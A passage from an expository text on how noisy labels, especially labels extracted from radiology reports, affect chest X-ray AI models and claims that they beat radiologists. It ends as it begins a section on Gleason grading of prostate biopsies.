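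In Hibi and colleagues' experiments, the penalty reduced the damage from wrong labels, but at low error rates the networks were still less accurate than the labels they learned from. When 5% of the labels are wrong, the labels have an AUC of about 0.95, well above the best network's. The researchers chose at random which labels to change, so even the "biased" readers were no more likely to miss a faint pneumonia than an obvious one. Hibi and colleagues conclude that a model can overcome individual readers' biases, which is broader than these results support. They consider a bias that all readers share "near impossible" to correct in training, and recommend checking for it with an outside test set.

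Weighting the network's 31 outputs differently can't correct an error that all the doctors tend to make. Suppose every doctor usually grades eyes with a certain faint lesion as healthy, and the network learns this. All 31 outputs then give "no retinopathy" a probability above 50%, and so does any weighted average of them.

If only one doctor noticed the lesion, that would not necessarily help. The network learns how much weight to give each doctor by predicting the other doctors' grades, and on these eyes that doctor's output would predict them badly. Training would therefore tend to reduce that doctor's weight.

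## Chest X-ray labels extracted from radiology reports

A panel of radiologists can label a few hundred chest X-rays, but a developer may want hundreds of thousands to train a model. Hospitals already have written reports for most of their X-rays, because radiologists write them as part of routine patient care. A program can extract labels from those reports without anyone looking at the images again.

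Two public collections made it standard to train chest X-ray models on labels extracted from radiology reports. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) released *ChestX-ray8*, with 108,948 X-rays from the U.S. National Institutes of Health (NIH) labeled for eight findings, then expanded it into ChestX-ray14, with 112,120 X-rays and 14 findings. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) released *CheXpert*, with 224,316 X-rays from 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. Radiologists labeled CheXpert's 500 test cases from the images, but all of its training labels came from reports.

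### From a sentence to a label

Suppose a report concludes, "Opacity at the left base, no pleural effusion, cannot exclude pneumothorax." The radiologist sees a cloudy area at the bottom of the left lung and no fluid around the lungs, but can't rule out air around them. CheXpert's labeling program applies handwritten rules in three stages:

1. It searches the report's "Impression" section, which summarizes the main findings, for phrases on a list that radiologists compiled. Here it finds "opacity", "pleural effusion" and "pneumothorax".
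2. It classifies each mention by checking for expressions of doubt, then for negation, then for further expressions of doubt. A mention that matches no rule is positive. Opacity is therefore positive, effusion negative and pneumothorax uncertain.
3. It combines all mentions of the same finding. One positive mention makes the finding positive, and otherwise one uncertain mention makes it uncertain. A finding that the report never mentions stays blank.

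The order of the checks matters because one negation rule matches the words "exclude pneumothorax", so a program that looked for negation first would mark the pneumothorax as absent. Both teams' programs also analyze how the words in a sentence depend on each other, because a simple text search might apply "clear of" only to the first item in "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion".

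Irvin and colleagues tested their program on 1,000 reports that two radiologists had labeled. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a program finds most of what it should and raises few false alarms. The program averaged 0.95 for finding terms, 0.90 for detecting negation and 0.77 for detecting uncertainty. It can still make crude mistakes, and *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) gives an example in which the program labeled a report as pneumonia although it concludes "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia".

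Blank labels are a substantial source of doubt. Garbin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2021), in *Structured dataset documentation*, counted the CheXpert training labels for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Reports explicitly ruled it out for 1,328 images and did not mention it for 154,971. Irvin and colleagues treated both groups as negative, so more than 99% of the negative labels for atelectasis come from reports that did not mention it.

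### Training on "uncertain"

The ChestX-ray14 program discards uncertain mentions, so "cannot exclude pneumothorax" has the same effect as not mentioning pneumothorax. CheXpert keeps "uncertain" as a separate label, which is very common for some findings. For consolidation, 12.8% of the training examinations are labeled uncertain and only 6.8% are labeled positive.

Irvin and colleagues compared five ways to train on these labels. They tested the resulting models on 200 examinations, with the majority vote of three radiologists as the reference. The table shows AUCs for the three findings where the choice mattered most:

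| Treatment of "uncertain" | Atelectasis | Enlarged heart | Consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 |
| Count it as absent | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 |
| Count it as present | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.899 |
| Replace it with a first model's prediction | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.939 |
| Train on it as a third category | 0.821 | 0.854 | 0.937 |

With just 200 examinations, the difference between the best and worst ways of handling uncertain labels was statistically significant only for atelectasis and an enlarged heart. The pattern still makes medical sense, because radiologists often write that an opacity may be "atelectasis versus consolidation", which makes both labels uncertain. When the panel looked at such images, it often decided that atelectasis was present and consolidation was not. Counting "uncertain" as present therefore helps with atelectasis and may hurt with consolidation.

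A bad choice of how to treat uncertain labels can ruin a model for one finding. In *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models*, Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) trained models to detect enlargement of the cardiomediastinum (the heart and the structures around it). Treating uncertain labels as negative gave an AUC of 0.69, while treating them as positive gave 0.30, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Uncertain labels outnumber positive ones for this finding. Many may come from phrases such as "stable cardiac contours", which Irvin and colleagues note can describe a heart of any size.

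### What a radiologist leaves out

Even a program that extracted the findings from every report correctly would produce some wrong labels, because radiologists don't write down everything an image shows. They write to answer another doctor's question, and they may omit findings that the doctor already knows about or doesn't need. They also use information from outside the image, such as the patient's history and earlier X-rays.

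*VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) measured the gap between labels taken from reports and labels taken from images. A radiologist labeled the Impression sections of the reports for CheXpert's 500 test examinations without seeing the images. Compared with the vote of five radiologists who had seen only the images, these labels had an average F1 score of 0.47 to 0.56, depending on how uncertain labels were counted. The CheXpert program scored 0.54. A program that read reports as well as a radiologist would therefore do little to close this gap.

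The direction of the disagreement depends on the finding:

| Finding | Positive on the image, negative in the report | Positive in the report, negative on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 101 | 15 |
| Atelectasis | 75 | 31 |
| Edema | 26 | 49 |
| Pleural effusion | 11 | 65 |
| Pneumothorax | 1 | 13 |

Intensive care patients may have a series of X-rays, and radiologists don't always mention an enlarged heart again if it hasn't changed. Edema and effusion show the opposite pattern. A radiologist who writes "decreased pulmonary edema" is comparing the image with an earlier one, but the panel saw only the current image, where the remaining fluid could be too faint to count.

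Models probably learn to reproduce some omissions because the image predicts them. Intensive care X-rays often show tubes and wires, so a network can learn that an enlarged heart on such an image usually goes unlabeled. Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern for atelectasis. After they adjusted for the other report labels, the odds that an image showed a medical device were only 0.28 times as high when the report mentioned atelectasis as when it didn't. They attribute this to radiologists focusing on more urgent changes in patients with such devices.

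*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) found that labels based on images often differed from labels based on reports. Two radiologists separately labeled the images and the reports of 650 examinations in Cambridge, and a senior radiologist settled disagreements about the images. Of the 794 findings labeled positive on the images, 59% were labeled negative in the reports, and 40% of the 618 labeled positive in the reports were labeled negative on the images.

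Not all of these are mistakes. A radiologist without the patient's history may call something an "opacity" when a colleague who knows the patient has a fever would call it "consolidation". The two radiologists agreed almost perfectly on which reports described consolidation (kappa 0.94), but those labels agreed poorly with labels made from the images (about 0.22). Fytas and colleagues argue that neither source is always better, since image labels record what is visible and report labels record a judgment made in context. The choice of labels can change which model looks best. The top model for atelectasis by report labels came ninth by image labels.

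Labels can differ even between sections of the same report. In a second set of 735 examinations, from a Boston hospital, labels from each report's "Findings" and "Impression" sections agreed with an average kappa of only 0.31.

### Oakden-Rayner's audit

Wang and colleagues had checked their program against human annotations of reports from another collection. This tested how accurately the program extracted labels from reports, but not whether the labels matched the images. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner (2019) reviewed the images themselves, looking at 50 from ChestX-ray14 for each label, about 700 in all, and 714 examinations from MURA, a Stanford collection of arm and shoulder X-rays.

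For ChestX-ray14 he calculated the positive predictive value, which is the share of images with a label that actually show the finding. He used a lenient rule that accepted any plausible sign of the finding, and a stricter one closer to clinical practice:

| Label | Documented by Wang and colleagues | Lenient rule | Clinical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| Atelectasis | 99% | 80% | 50% |
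| Nodule | 96% | 76% | 64% |
| Pleural effusion | 93% | 74% | 70% |
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Normal | 87% | 76% | 62% |
| Mass | 75% | 64% | 46% |
| Pneumonia | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| Emphysema | not given | 14% | 10% |

Most values were 10 to 30 points below the documented ones, even under the lenient rule. The emphysema label was meant for a lung disease, but 86% of the images with that label showed subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The program had matched the word "emphysema" in the reports without distinguishing between the two conditions.

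The individual figures are rough. With 50 images per label, a value of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 points. Oakden-Rayner read the images alone, without patient histories, and used the public versions, which have fewer shades of gray than the originals. The heart often appeared solid white, which hid anything behind it. He also checked only images that had a given label, so the percentages don't measure how many findings the labels missed.

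Repeated X-rays of the same patient may make the label errors harder to average out. Patients with more than one X-ray account for 84% of ChestX-ray14, and many of them were probably in intensive care, where consecutive images can look nearly identical. If a radiologist writes only "no change" each day, the labels for many similar images omit the same findings.

Radiologists made the MURA labels themselves, marking each examination "normal" or "abnormal" while interpreting it. Oakden-Rayner found that they had marked 92% of the examinations with fractures as abnormal, but only 60% of those with worn joints. Many radiologists may have taken "normal" to mean normal for the patient's age. Labels made during routine care can therefore have consistent gaps even when no program extracts them from report text.

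### Pneumothorax and the chest drain

Pneumothorax had the best match between documented and audited values, but in 80% of the images that Oakden-Rayner reviewed, the patient already had a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to let the air out. Often the lung no longer looked collapsed. The label might be true of the patient, but the tube was the clearest thing for a network to learn from the image. Among the images without a drain, only 60% of the labels were right.

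This is an example of hidden stratification, in which one label covers visibly different groups of cases that no one has labeled separately. A model can do well on the largest group but badly on a more important one, and its overall score may not show this. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, tested a model trained on ChestX-ray14. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases treated with a chest drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Doctors would most want a model to find the untreated cases, because these can be fatal.

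A test set with labels from the same program would not expose the problem, because it would contain the same drains. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found further evidence that models rely on drains and traced part of an accuracy gap between men and women to the drains. Researchers still use ChestX-ray14, sometimes with more caution. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) cited Oakden-Rayner's audit and repeated its main test on X-rays where a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax.

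### Whether radiologists' labels train better models

Health Imaging's *Why deep learning trained on radiologist-labeled data may be worth added time* describes a study by Hallinan and colleagues in Singapore. Four radiologists relabeled ChestX-ray14 for pneumothorax and marked 5,138 images positive, close to the 5,302 positives extracted from the reports. The researchers trained three kinds of network on each set of labels. All three did better with the radiologists' labels, and the advantage was larger on 525 X-rays from a Singapore emergency department.

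*Automated Labeling of German Chest X-Ray Radiology Reports using Deep Learning* (2023) compared pneumothorax models trained on three sets of labels. The AUC was 0.858 with labels from a rule-based program, 0.939 with labels from a trained neural network and 0.934 with manual labels. The rule-based program was much worse than the neural network at recognizing negation, with an F1 score of 0.51 against 0.89.

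Pneumothorax may be unusually well suited to report-derived labels, because radiologists rarely leave out something so urgent. In the 500 CheXpert examinations, the panel saw only one pneumothorax that was negative in the report. Extracting labels from the text more accurately can therefore fix much of what is wrong with them, though it can't add the missing untreated cases. It would help much less for an enlarged heart, which reports often omit.

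### Labels that match what radiologists see

VisualCheXbert is designed to use the text of a report to predict what a radiologist would see on the image. Jain and colleagues first trained an image model on CheXpert's report-derived labels. They ran it on X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,110 images from Boston, and then trained a language model to predict the image model's output from each report. A final step corrected each label using the predictions for all 14. It could learn, for example, that when a report describes an enlarged heart, radiologists viewing the image usually also mark the broader category "enlarged cardiomediastinum".

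| Source of labels | Average F1 against the image panel |
|---|---|
| Radiologist reading the report | 0.47–0.56 |
| CheXpert program | 0.54 |
| CheXpert program with a correction step | 0.65 |
| VisualCheXbert without its correction step | 0.61 |
| VisualCheXbert | 0.68 |

VisualCheXbert matched the panel better than a radiologist reading the same reports did. Most of its gain did not require the image model, since adding a correction step to the old program achieved 0.11 of the 0.14 improvement. Part of that 0.11 arose because the radiologist who labeled the reports had been told to mark only the most specific finding, while the panel also marked the broader categories.

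The version without the correction step is more relevant to whether a model can surpass its labels. Its image model had learned only from report-derived labels, yet it helped produce labels that matched the panel better (0.61 against 0.54). Irvin and colleagues had found something similar when they compared their model's curves with the kind of labels it was trained on. For four of five findings, all but atelectasis, the report-derived labels fell on or below the curve, even when every uncertain label was counted as correct.

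In the study that also tested uncertain labels, Jain and colleagues then trained new image models on the different labels. VisualCheXbert's labels had an average F1 score of 0.73, weighted by how common each finding was, compared with 0.55 for the best alternative. The image models trained on these labels differed less, with AUCs of 0.87 and 0.83 respectively, perhaps because training averaged out some of the errors in the worse labels. Detection of atelectasis and enlarged cardiomediastinum improved most, while detection of pleural effusion did not improve. The comparison probably favors VisualCheXbert a little, because its correction step had been fitted to the same 500 test examinations.

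### Language-model labelers in 2025 and 2026

Newer programs use large language models, which can interpret reports without a list of phrases. *CLEAR* (2025) reports 15.8% higher accuracy on positive findings than the best older program, averaged over 13 conditions. Language models also make it easier to cover more findings. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) used one to label reports and then trained a smaller program on those labels, extending coverage from 13 findings to 76.

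A general-purpose model is not automatically better than an older specialized one. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ChestPheNoT*, compared several programs on three sets of reports that people had labeled. CheXbert is an older language model that learned from both rule-based and expert labels. The table gives F1 scores for findings that were present:

| Program | 685 Boston reports | 350 Boston reports, different label scheme | 200 NIH reports |
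|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert rules | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| CheXbert | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, given one example | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| ChestPheNoT, largest version | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

ChestPheNoT was trained on labels from CheXbert, so comparing the two is a small test of whether a model can surpass its labeler. ChestPheNoT outscored CheXbert by 2.0 points on the NIH reports (margin of error 0.5 to 3.7) but scored 3.9 points lower on the first Boston set. It processes each report five times and keeps only findings that appear at least three times, which may account for some of its advantage. Uncertain findings remained the hardest for the main programs compared. These scores all measure agreement with people who read the reports, so they don't account for anything the radiologist saw but left out.

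Developers also use such labels to test models, and even random errors in the labels can seriously distort the results. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated 10,000 patients, 1,000 of them with a disease. If a labeling program finds every diseased patient but has 90% specificity, it also labels 900 healthy patients as diseased. A perfect imaging model would then agree with only 1,000 of the 1,900 positive labels, and its measured sensitivity would be 53%. If 3,000 of the patients had the disease, the perfect model's measured sensitivity would be 81% with the same program.

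## Claims that chest X-ray models outperform radiologists

Labels derived from radiology reports are too unreliable to show whether a model reads X-rays better than radiologists, so researchers making that comparison usually ask radiologists to relabel the test images. The best-known claim came from Stanford in November 2017, when *Algorithm better at diagnosing pneumonia than radiologists* (Kubota, 2017) announced a model that diagnosed pneumonia "better than expert radiologists working alone". The model, CheXNet, was trained on ChestX-ray14, where up to half of the pneumonia labels were wrong by Oakden-Rayner's count.

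### CheXNet's test on pneumonia

In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) asked four Stanford radiologists to label 420 X-rays from the same collection. The radiologists had 4 to 28 years of experience, and one specialized in chest radiology. They worked separately, saw only the frontal view and had no patient history. There was no independent reference standard, so the team scored each radiologist against the majority vote of the other three, and the model against the majority vote of every group of three. The model's AUC was 0.788, and all four radiologists' points fell below its curve.

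Rajpurkar and colleagues first claimed that CheXNet exceeded the average radiologist on sensitivity and specificity. In a December 2017 revision, they instead claimed that it had a higher F1 score.

F1 measures how well two sets of positive answers overlap. It is twice the number of images marked positive in both sets, divided by the total number of positive answers in the two sets. If two radiologists each see pneumonia in 50 X-rays and agree on 20 of them, F1 is 2 × 20 / (50 + 50), or 0.40. X-rays that both radiologists call healthy don't affect F1.

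The Stanford ML Group reports on its project page that CheXNet had an F1 score of 0.435, compared with an average of 0.387 for the radiologists, a statistically significant difference. But the best of the four radiologists scored 0.442, so the model ranked second among the five.

Each radiologist's score was the average of four F1 scores, three against colleagues and one against CheXNet. Including CheXNet raised the radiologists' average to 0.387, even though it meant counting disagreement with the model as an error. F1 is the same whichever set of answers serves as the reference, so the radiologists' average F1 against CheXNet equaled the model's own score, 0.435. Without that comparison, their average would have been (4 × 0.387 − 0.435) / 3, or about 0.371.

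CheXNet therefore agreed with the radiologists more than they agreed with each other. This would happen if the model averaged out individual habits, but also if it copied the mistakes most radiologists make. The scores are also low. At an F1 of 0.371, two radiologists who each saw pneumonia in 50 X-rays would agree on only 18 or 19 of them, which leaves little basis for deciding who was right.

F1 also depends on how readily a reader marks an X-ray as showing pneumonia. If 50 X-rays are positive in the reference labels and a cautious reader marks only 25, the reader's F1 can't exceed 0.67, even if all 25 are right. The radiologists did not know how common pneumonia was in the test, so they could not adjust for this.

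### A separate panel and nine other radiologists

The same group soon ran a better test in *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018). They tested a successor called CheXNeXt on 420 X-rays, using the majority vote of three chest specialists as the reference. Nine other radiologists, three of them still in training, read the same images. The team fitted one curve to all nine radiologists' results, which avoids the bias of comparing a model's curve with an average reader.

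CheXNeXt's AUC for pneumonia was slightly higher than the radiologists', but the margin of error for the difference ran from −0.087 to 0.125. A year after the announcement, the group's own data no longer showed a significant advantage on pneumonia. Of the 14 findings, the model was significantly better on one and the radiologists on three:

| Finding | Radiologists' AUC | CheXNeXt's AUC | Significant difference |
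|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.808 | 0.862 | Model better |
| Pneumonia | 0.823 | 0.851 | No |
| Enlarged heart | 0.888 | 0.831 | Radiologists better |
| Hernia | 0.985 | 0.851 | Radiologists better |
| Emphysema | 0.911 | 0.704 | Radiologists better |

The model and the radiologists did not differ significantly on the other nine findings, but that does not prove they were equal. For fibrosis, the radiologists could have been ahead by as much as 0.198.

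The model's poor result on emphysema probably comes from its training labels, since most of the images labeled "emphysema" showed air trapped under the skin. More images can't average out an error that affects most of the positive labels. Rajpurkar and colleagues had tried to repair the labels by training a first set of networks and marking a finding as present if it was in the original label or those networks predicted it. This could add findings missing from a report, but it never removed a positive label, so the wrong emphysema labels stayed.

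### The CheXpert test and a model without extracted labels

Irvin and colleagues used a similar design for the 500 CheXpert test examinations. Five of the eight radiologists who labeled them set the reference by majority vote, and the team compared the model with the other three. The model's curve passed above all three radiologists' points for an enlarged heart, edema and pleural effusion, and above two of them for consolidation. All three radiologists did better than the model on atelectasis.

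The model did not beat the three radiologists' majority vote even on its best findings, and Irvin and colleagues did not test whether any of the differences were statistically significant. The model may also have had a small advantage, because three of the five reference radiologists had labeled the 200 examinations that the team used to choose the final model for each finding. That choice could favor a model that shared their labeling habits.

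CheXNeXt beat radiologists on atelectasis and did worse than them on an enlarged heart, while the CheXpert model did the reverse. Different training labels may explain part of the difference. On Stanford reports, the program that labeled ChestX-ray14, CheXNeXt's training set, found mentions of an enlarged heart with an F1 of 0.65, against 0.97 for CheXpert's program. The two panels may also have used different thresholds for atelectasis.

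A third model supports the idea that the panel matters. Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022), in *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images*, trained CheXzero on 377,110 X-rays from Boston and their reports, without extracting any labels. The model learned to match X-rays to their reports. To test it for consolidation, the team checked whether an image matched "consolidation" better than "no consolidation".

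On the CheXpert test, CheXzero's F1 averaged 0.606 over five findings, not significantly different from three radiologists' 0.619. It scored significantly higher than the radiologists on an enlarged heart (0.743 against 0.678) and significantly lower on atelectasis (0.646 against 0.692). CheXzero had the same strength and weakness as Irvin and colleagues' model, although it learned from another hospital's X-rays by a different method. The pattern may therefore come as much from the panel that labeled the test and the three comparison radiologists as from the models.

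CheXzero used labels for model selection. Tiu and colleagues saved many versions during training and combined the ten that scored best on labeled validation examinations. The best single version had an F1 of only 0.563. The combined model's average AUC was 0.889, below the 0.931 of the best model trained on CheXpert's extracted labels.

### Findings that four radiologists missed

Majkowska and colleagues at Google (2019) were more careful with the reference standard. They built models for four findings that doctors can often assess from an X-ray alone: pneumothorax, nodules or masses, fractures, and airspace opacity. According to Google Research, a text-reading model extracted labels for more than 560,000 X-rays from Indian hospitals. Radiologists also labeled about 37,000 images from India and ChestX-ray14 by looking at the images themselves.

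Three radiologists set the reference for every test image and settled their disagreements in an anonymous online discussion. Radiology Today's *AI Improves Chest X-Ray Interpretation* reports that their overall agreement rose from about 41% after the first reading to almost 97% after discussion. Four other radiologists then read the test images for comparison. The models performed about as well as these radiologists on all four findings, in both the Indian and the American images.

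For each finding, Radiology Today shows an X-ray that the model classified correctly and all four comparison radiologists missed. Some findings like these might never have entered the reference labels without the panel's discussion, because often only one panel member had noticed them at first. Google Research notes that the models often caught findings that radiologists consistently missed, and vice versa. The models and radiologists therefore made partly different mistakes, though their overall accuracy was similar.

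The choice of test images changed scores by more than most of the gaps between models and radiologists. The radiologists used for comparison found about 79% of the pneumothoraces in the ChestX-ray14 images but 52% in the Indian images. A model that found 65% in both sets would score below the radiologists on ChestX-ray14 and above them on the Indian images.

### Tests against CT

A CT scan can reveal many tumors that every reader of an X-ray misses. Radiology Today describes a South Korean study of 800 X-rays from four hospitals. Of these X-rays, 600 showed at least one malignant nodule confirmed by CT or pathology. Twelve radiologists read the X-rays first without detection software and then with it. With the software, their average sensitivity rose from 65.1% to 70.3%, and false alarms per X-ray fell from 0.20 to 0.18.

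Even with the software's help, the radiologists missed nearly a third of the cancers. Their unaided sensitivity was close to the 66.4% that Huh and colleagues measured against pathology. In one of the Korean cases, two readers marked the wrong part of the chest and a third called the X-ray normal. All three found the tumor after seeing the software's mark, and a CT scan the next day showed a 25-millimeter mass.

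This is good evidence that software can draw attention to real tumors. It doesn't show that the software alone is more accurate than radiologists, because the improvement came from radiologists who decided which of its marks to accept.

### Commercial systems

Claims about finished products conflict. Ridley's *AI outperforms physicians for interpreting chest x-rays* describes a 2019 study in which an algorithm classified X-rays more accurately than a group of 15 physicians, including chest radiologists. But radiologists outperformed four commercial algorithms at identifying disease in a 2023 study led by Louis Plesner of Herlev and Gentofte Hospital in Copenhagen, according to AuntMinnie's *Louis Plesner talks AI x-ray exam reads vs. radiologists'*.

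A 2026 study at the Technical University of Munich tested whether such systems help radiologists with ordinary patients. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* reports that five radiologists, with one to six years of experience, read X-rays from 1,200 consecutive patients. Each radiologist read them five times, at least two weeks apart, once alone and once with each of four commercial systems.

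None of the systems consistently improved the radiologists' accuracy. In several radiologist-system pairings, accuracy fell on pleural effusions and nodules because the radiologist reported more false positives. Three of the five radiologists read 6 to 17 seconds faster per case, and four felt more confident.

The reference standard was the hospital's final report, plus CT findings for patients who had a scan. If a system correctly detected something the report had missed and the patient had no CT, the finding counted as a false positive. The study may understate what the systems found, but it still gives hospitals little reason to expect better diagnoses.

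Using consecutive patients probably matters too, because disease is often far more common in test sets than among a hospital's usual patients. Suppose a system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity for some finding. If 12% of patients have it, 55% of the system's alarms are correct. If only 2% have it, about 16% are correct, and a radiologist who trusts the system as much as before will report many findings that aren't there.

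### Models that write whole reports

Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly tested models that write a full report instead of scoring a list of findings. These models learn from radiologists' reports, so comparing their reports with those radiologists write is close to comparing the models with the people who labeled their training data. Other radiologists usually judge both sets of reports.

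MedTech Dive describes an early test with 500 emergency department X-rays. The model's reports were similar in quality to those of the hospital's own radiologists and better than those of a service that reads X-rays remotely.

*A Reasoning-Enabled Vision–Language Foundation Model for Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared reports on 80 X-rays by a model called CheXOne with reports by five residents, who are doctors in training. Six senior radiologists, who did not know who had written each report, preferred the resident's in 45% of cases and CheXOne's in 30%, and rated the two as equal in 25%. Zhang and colleagues describe CheXOne as comparable or better in 55% of cases, but by the same count the residents were comparable or better in 70%.

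Residents took an average of 65 seconds to edit CheXOne's drafts, compared with 179 seconds to write a report themselves, and the senior radiologists' review took about as long either way. But the drafts tended to describe changes since an earlier X-ray even when the model had been given only one image. Zhang and colleagues trace this to the training reports, where such comparisons are common. The radiologists who wrote those reports had the earlier image.

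*A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), a larger study from the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft, describes MAIRA-X, a model trained on 2.4 million examinations that can use each patient's earlier X-rays and reports. Nine radiologists, three to each examination, reviewed reports for 600 examinations without knowing which reports came from the model. Half of the examinations matched the hospital's expected mix of patients, and the other half all included tubes or lines. The team analyzed the 561 examinations with three valid reviews.

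The reviewers found critical errors in 4.6% of MAIRA-X's reports and 3.0% of the radiologists' original reports, a statistically significant difference. Most of the model's additional errors were omissions. The model left out at least one finding or device in 12.7% of its reports, compared with 8.0% for the radiologists. The rates of wrong sentences were similar (12.3% and 11.0%).

As with CheXNet, the team described its result more cautiously over time. An earlier abstract of *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*, by Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, gave the same two rates of critical errors and called them "comparable". The current version says the model's reports had slightly more critical errors and gives a p-value of 0.006.

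Hwang and colleagues in South Korea tested KARA-CXR, a commercial model trained on 8.8 million reports, as described in ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026). The study included 1,539 people from intensive care, an emergency department, health checkups and a public outpatient dataset. Seven chest radiologists judged the reports, and the comparison with radiologists' reports left out intensive care. The judges accepted 88.4% of the model's reports and 89.2% of the radiologists' with at most minor changes.

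Radiologists' reports needed fewer changes in all three of the later studies:

| Model | Compared with | Model's reports needing no change | Human reports needing no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXOne | Residents | 25% | 30% |
| MAIRA-X | Original hospital reports | 79.3% | 84.6% |
| KARA-CXR | Radiologists' reports | 66.8% | 75.7% |

The percentages aren't comparable between rows. For example, CheXOne's reviewers could change a report for style alone, while MAIRA-X's reviewers were told to ignore style.

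KARA-CXR had much higher sensitivity than the radiologists' reports for abnormalities that called for referral (81.2% against 59.4%), as AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* also reports. Its specificity was lower (81.0% against 93.6%). Among 1,000 people of whom 100 have such an abnormality, the model would correctly flag about 22 more people than the radiologists' reports and wrongly flag about 113 more.

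The difference in operating point may explain that whole gap. If scores for healthy and abnormal X-rays follow two bell curves of equal width, a common simplification, both pairs of figures lie almost exactly on one ROC curve with an AUC of about 0.89. The model would then be no better than the radiologists at telling the two groups apart, but would flag X-rays as abnormal more readily. The radiologists' measured sensitivity may also understate their ability, since they may have left out abnormalities the patient's doctor already knew about.

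It is easier to show that AI helps radiologists draft reports than that it outperforms them. In a study of 758 X-rays, AI drafts cut five radiologists' average reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds and improved the quality of their reports, according to Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*.

### Which claims hold up

The claim about pneumonia is the weakest, partly because an X-ray often can't settle the diagnosis. Suppose 100 patients have the same hazy patch, caused by pneumonia in 60 and by fluid in 40. Anyone who sees only the images does best by calling all 100 pneumonia, and gets 40 wrong. A radiologist who also knows which patients have a fever could avoid most of those errors. A model can therefore beat radiologists in a test without patient histories and still be less accurate than the same radiologists at work. Rajpurkar and colleagues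 acknowledged in both papers that their readers lacked histories and earlier X-rays. *CheXNet* also notes that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need a side view, and calls its estimate of the radiologists' performance conservative.

There is better evidence that a model trained mostly on labels taken from radiology reports can match individual radiologists on several findings when both see only the image. CheXNeXt, the CheXpert model and Google's models all did so when judged against separate panels of radiologists. The Danish result suggests that this doesn't hold for every commercial product.

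Evidence that models outperform individual radiologists is limited to particular findings, such as an enlarged heart in the CheXpert test, and the result can reverse with a different panel of radiologists. The evidence that the CheXpert model outperformed its own training labels is stronger, because those labels fell on or below the model's performance curve for most findings. However, part of that lead may reflect what radiologists leave out of their reports.

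Duggan and colleagues point out that a reading of the X-ray is often the only reference available. CT allows a stricter test for nodules and some other findings. Researchers could give radiologists the patient's history and earlier X-rays, set the model's threshold to match the radiologists' specificity, and score the model and the radiologists against CT scans of every patient, including those whose X-rays looked normal.

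## Gleason grading of prostate biopsies

A biopsy can usually show whether a man has prostate cancer, but pathologists often disagree about how aggressive the cancer looks. A urologist typically uses a needle to take 10 to 12 thin cores of tissue from the prostate. A laboratory slices and stains the cores, and a pathologist examines the slices under a microscope.

The pathologist grades the cancer by how its glands are arranged, using the Gleason system, which dates from 1966. In pattern 3, the cancer forms separate glands. In pattern 4, the glands are poorly formed, fused together or sieve-like, and in pattern 5 the cells grow in strands or singly. Pathologists now rarely report patterns 1 and 2. The Gleason score of a biopsy adds the most common pattern to the highest of the others, so a biopsy with mostly pattern 3 and some pattern 4 scores 3 + 4. If there is only one pattern, it counts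 twice. The scores fall into five grade groups, from the best outlook to the worst:

| Grade group | Gleason scores |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 + 3 |
| 2 | 3 + 4 |
| 3 | 4 + 3 |
| 4 | 4 + 4, 3 + 5, 5 + 3 |
| 5 | 4 + 5, 5 + 4, 5 + 5 |

Doctors generally monitor a grade group 1 cancer without treating it right away, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Uropathology*. A higher grade makes surgery or radiation more likely, so a few glands on the border between patterns 3 and 4 can affect whether a man has his prostate removed. After surgery, a pathologist grades the whole prostate, and that grade helps doctors decide whether to add radiation or hormone treatment.

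### How often pathologists agree

Pathologists disagree on 30% to 50% of Gleason grades, according to studies cited in *Predicting prostate cancer specific-mortality with artificial intelligence-based Gleason grading* (Wulczyn, Nagpal and colleagues, 2021). Specialists in urological pathology are more consistent, but they also disagree on difficult cases. *Identification of areas of grading difficulties in prostate cancer* (Egevad, Swanberg and colleagues, 2020) analyzed the grades that 23 leading specialists gave to 87 biopsies, chosen to include problem cases. For 36 of the biopsies, no grade won two-thirds of the votes.

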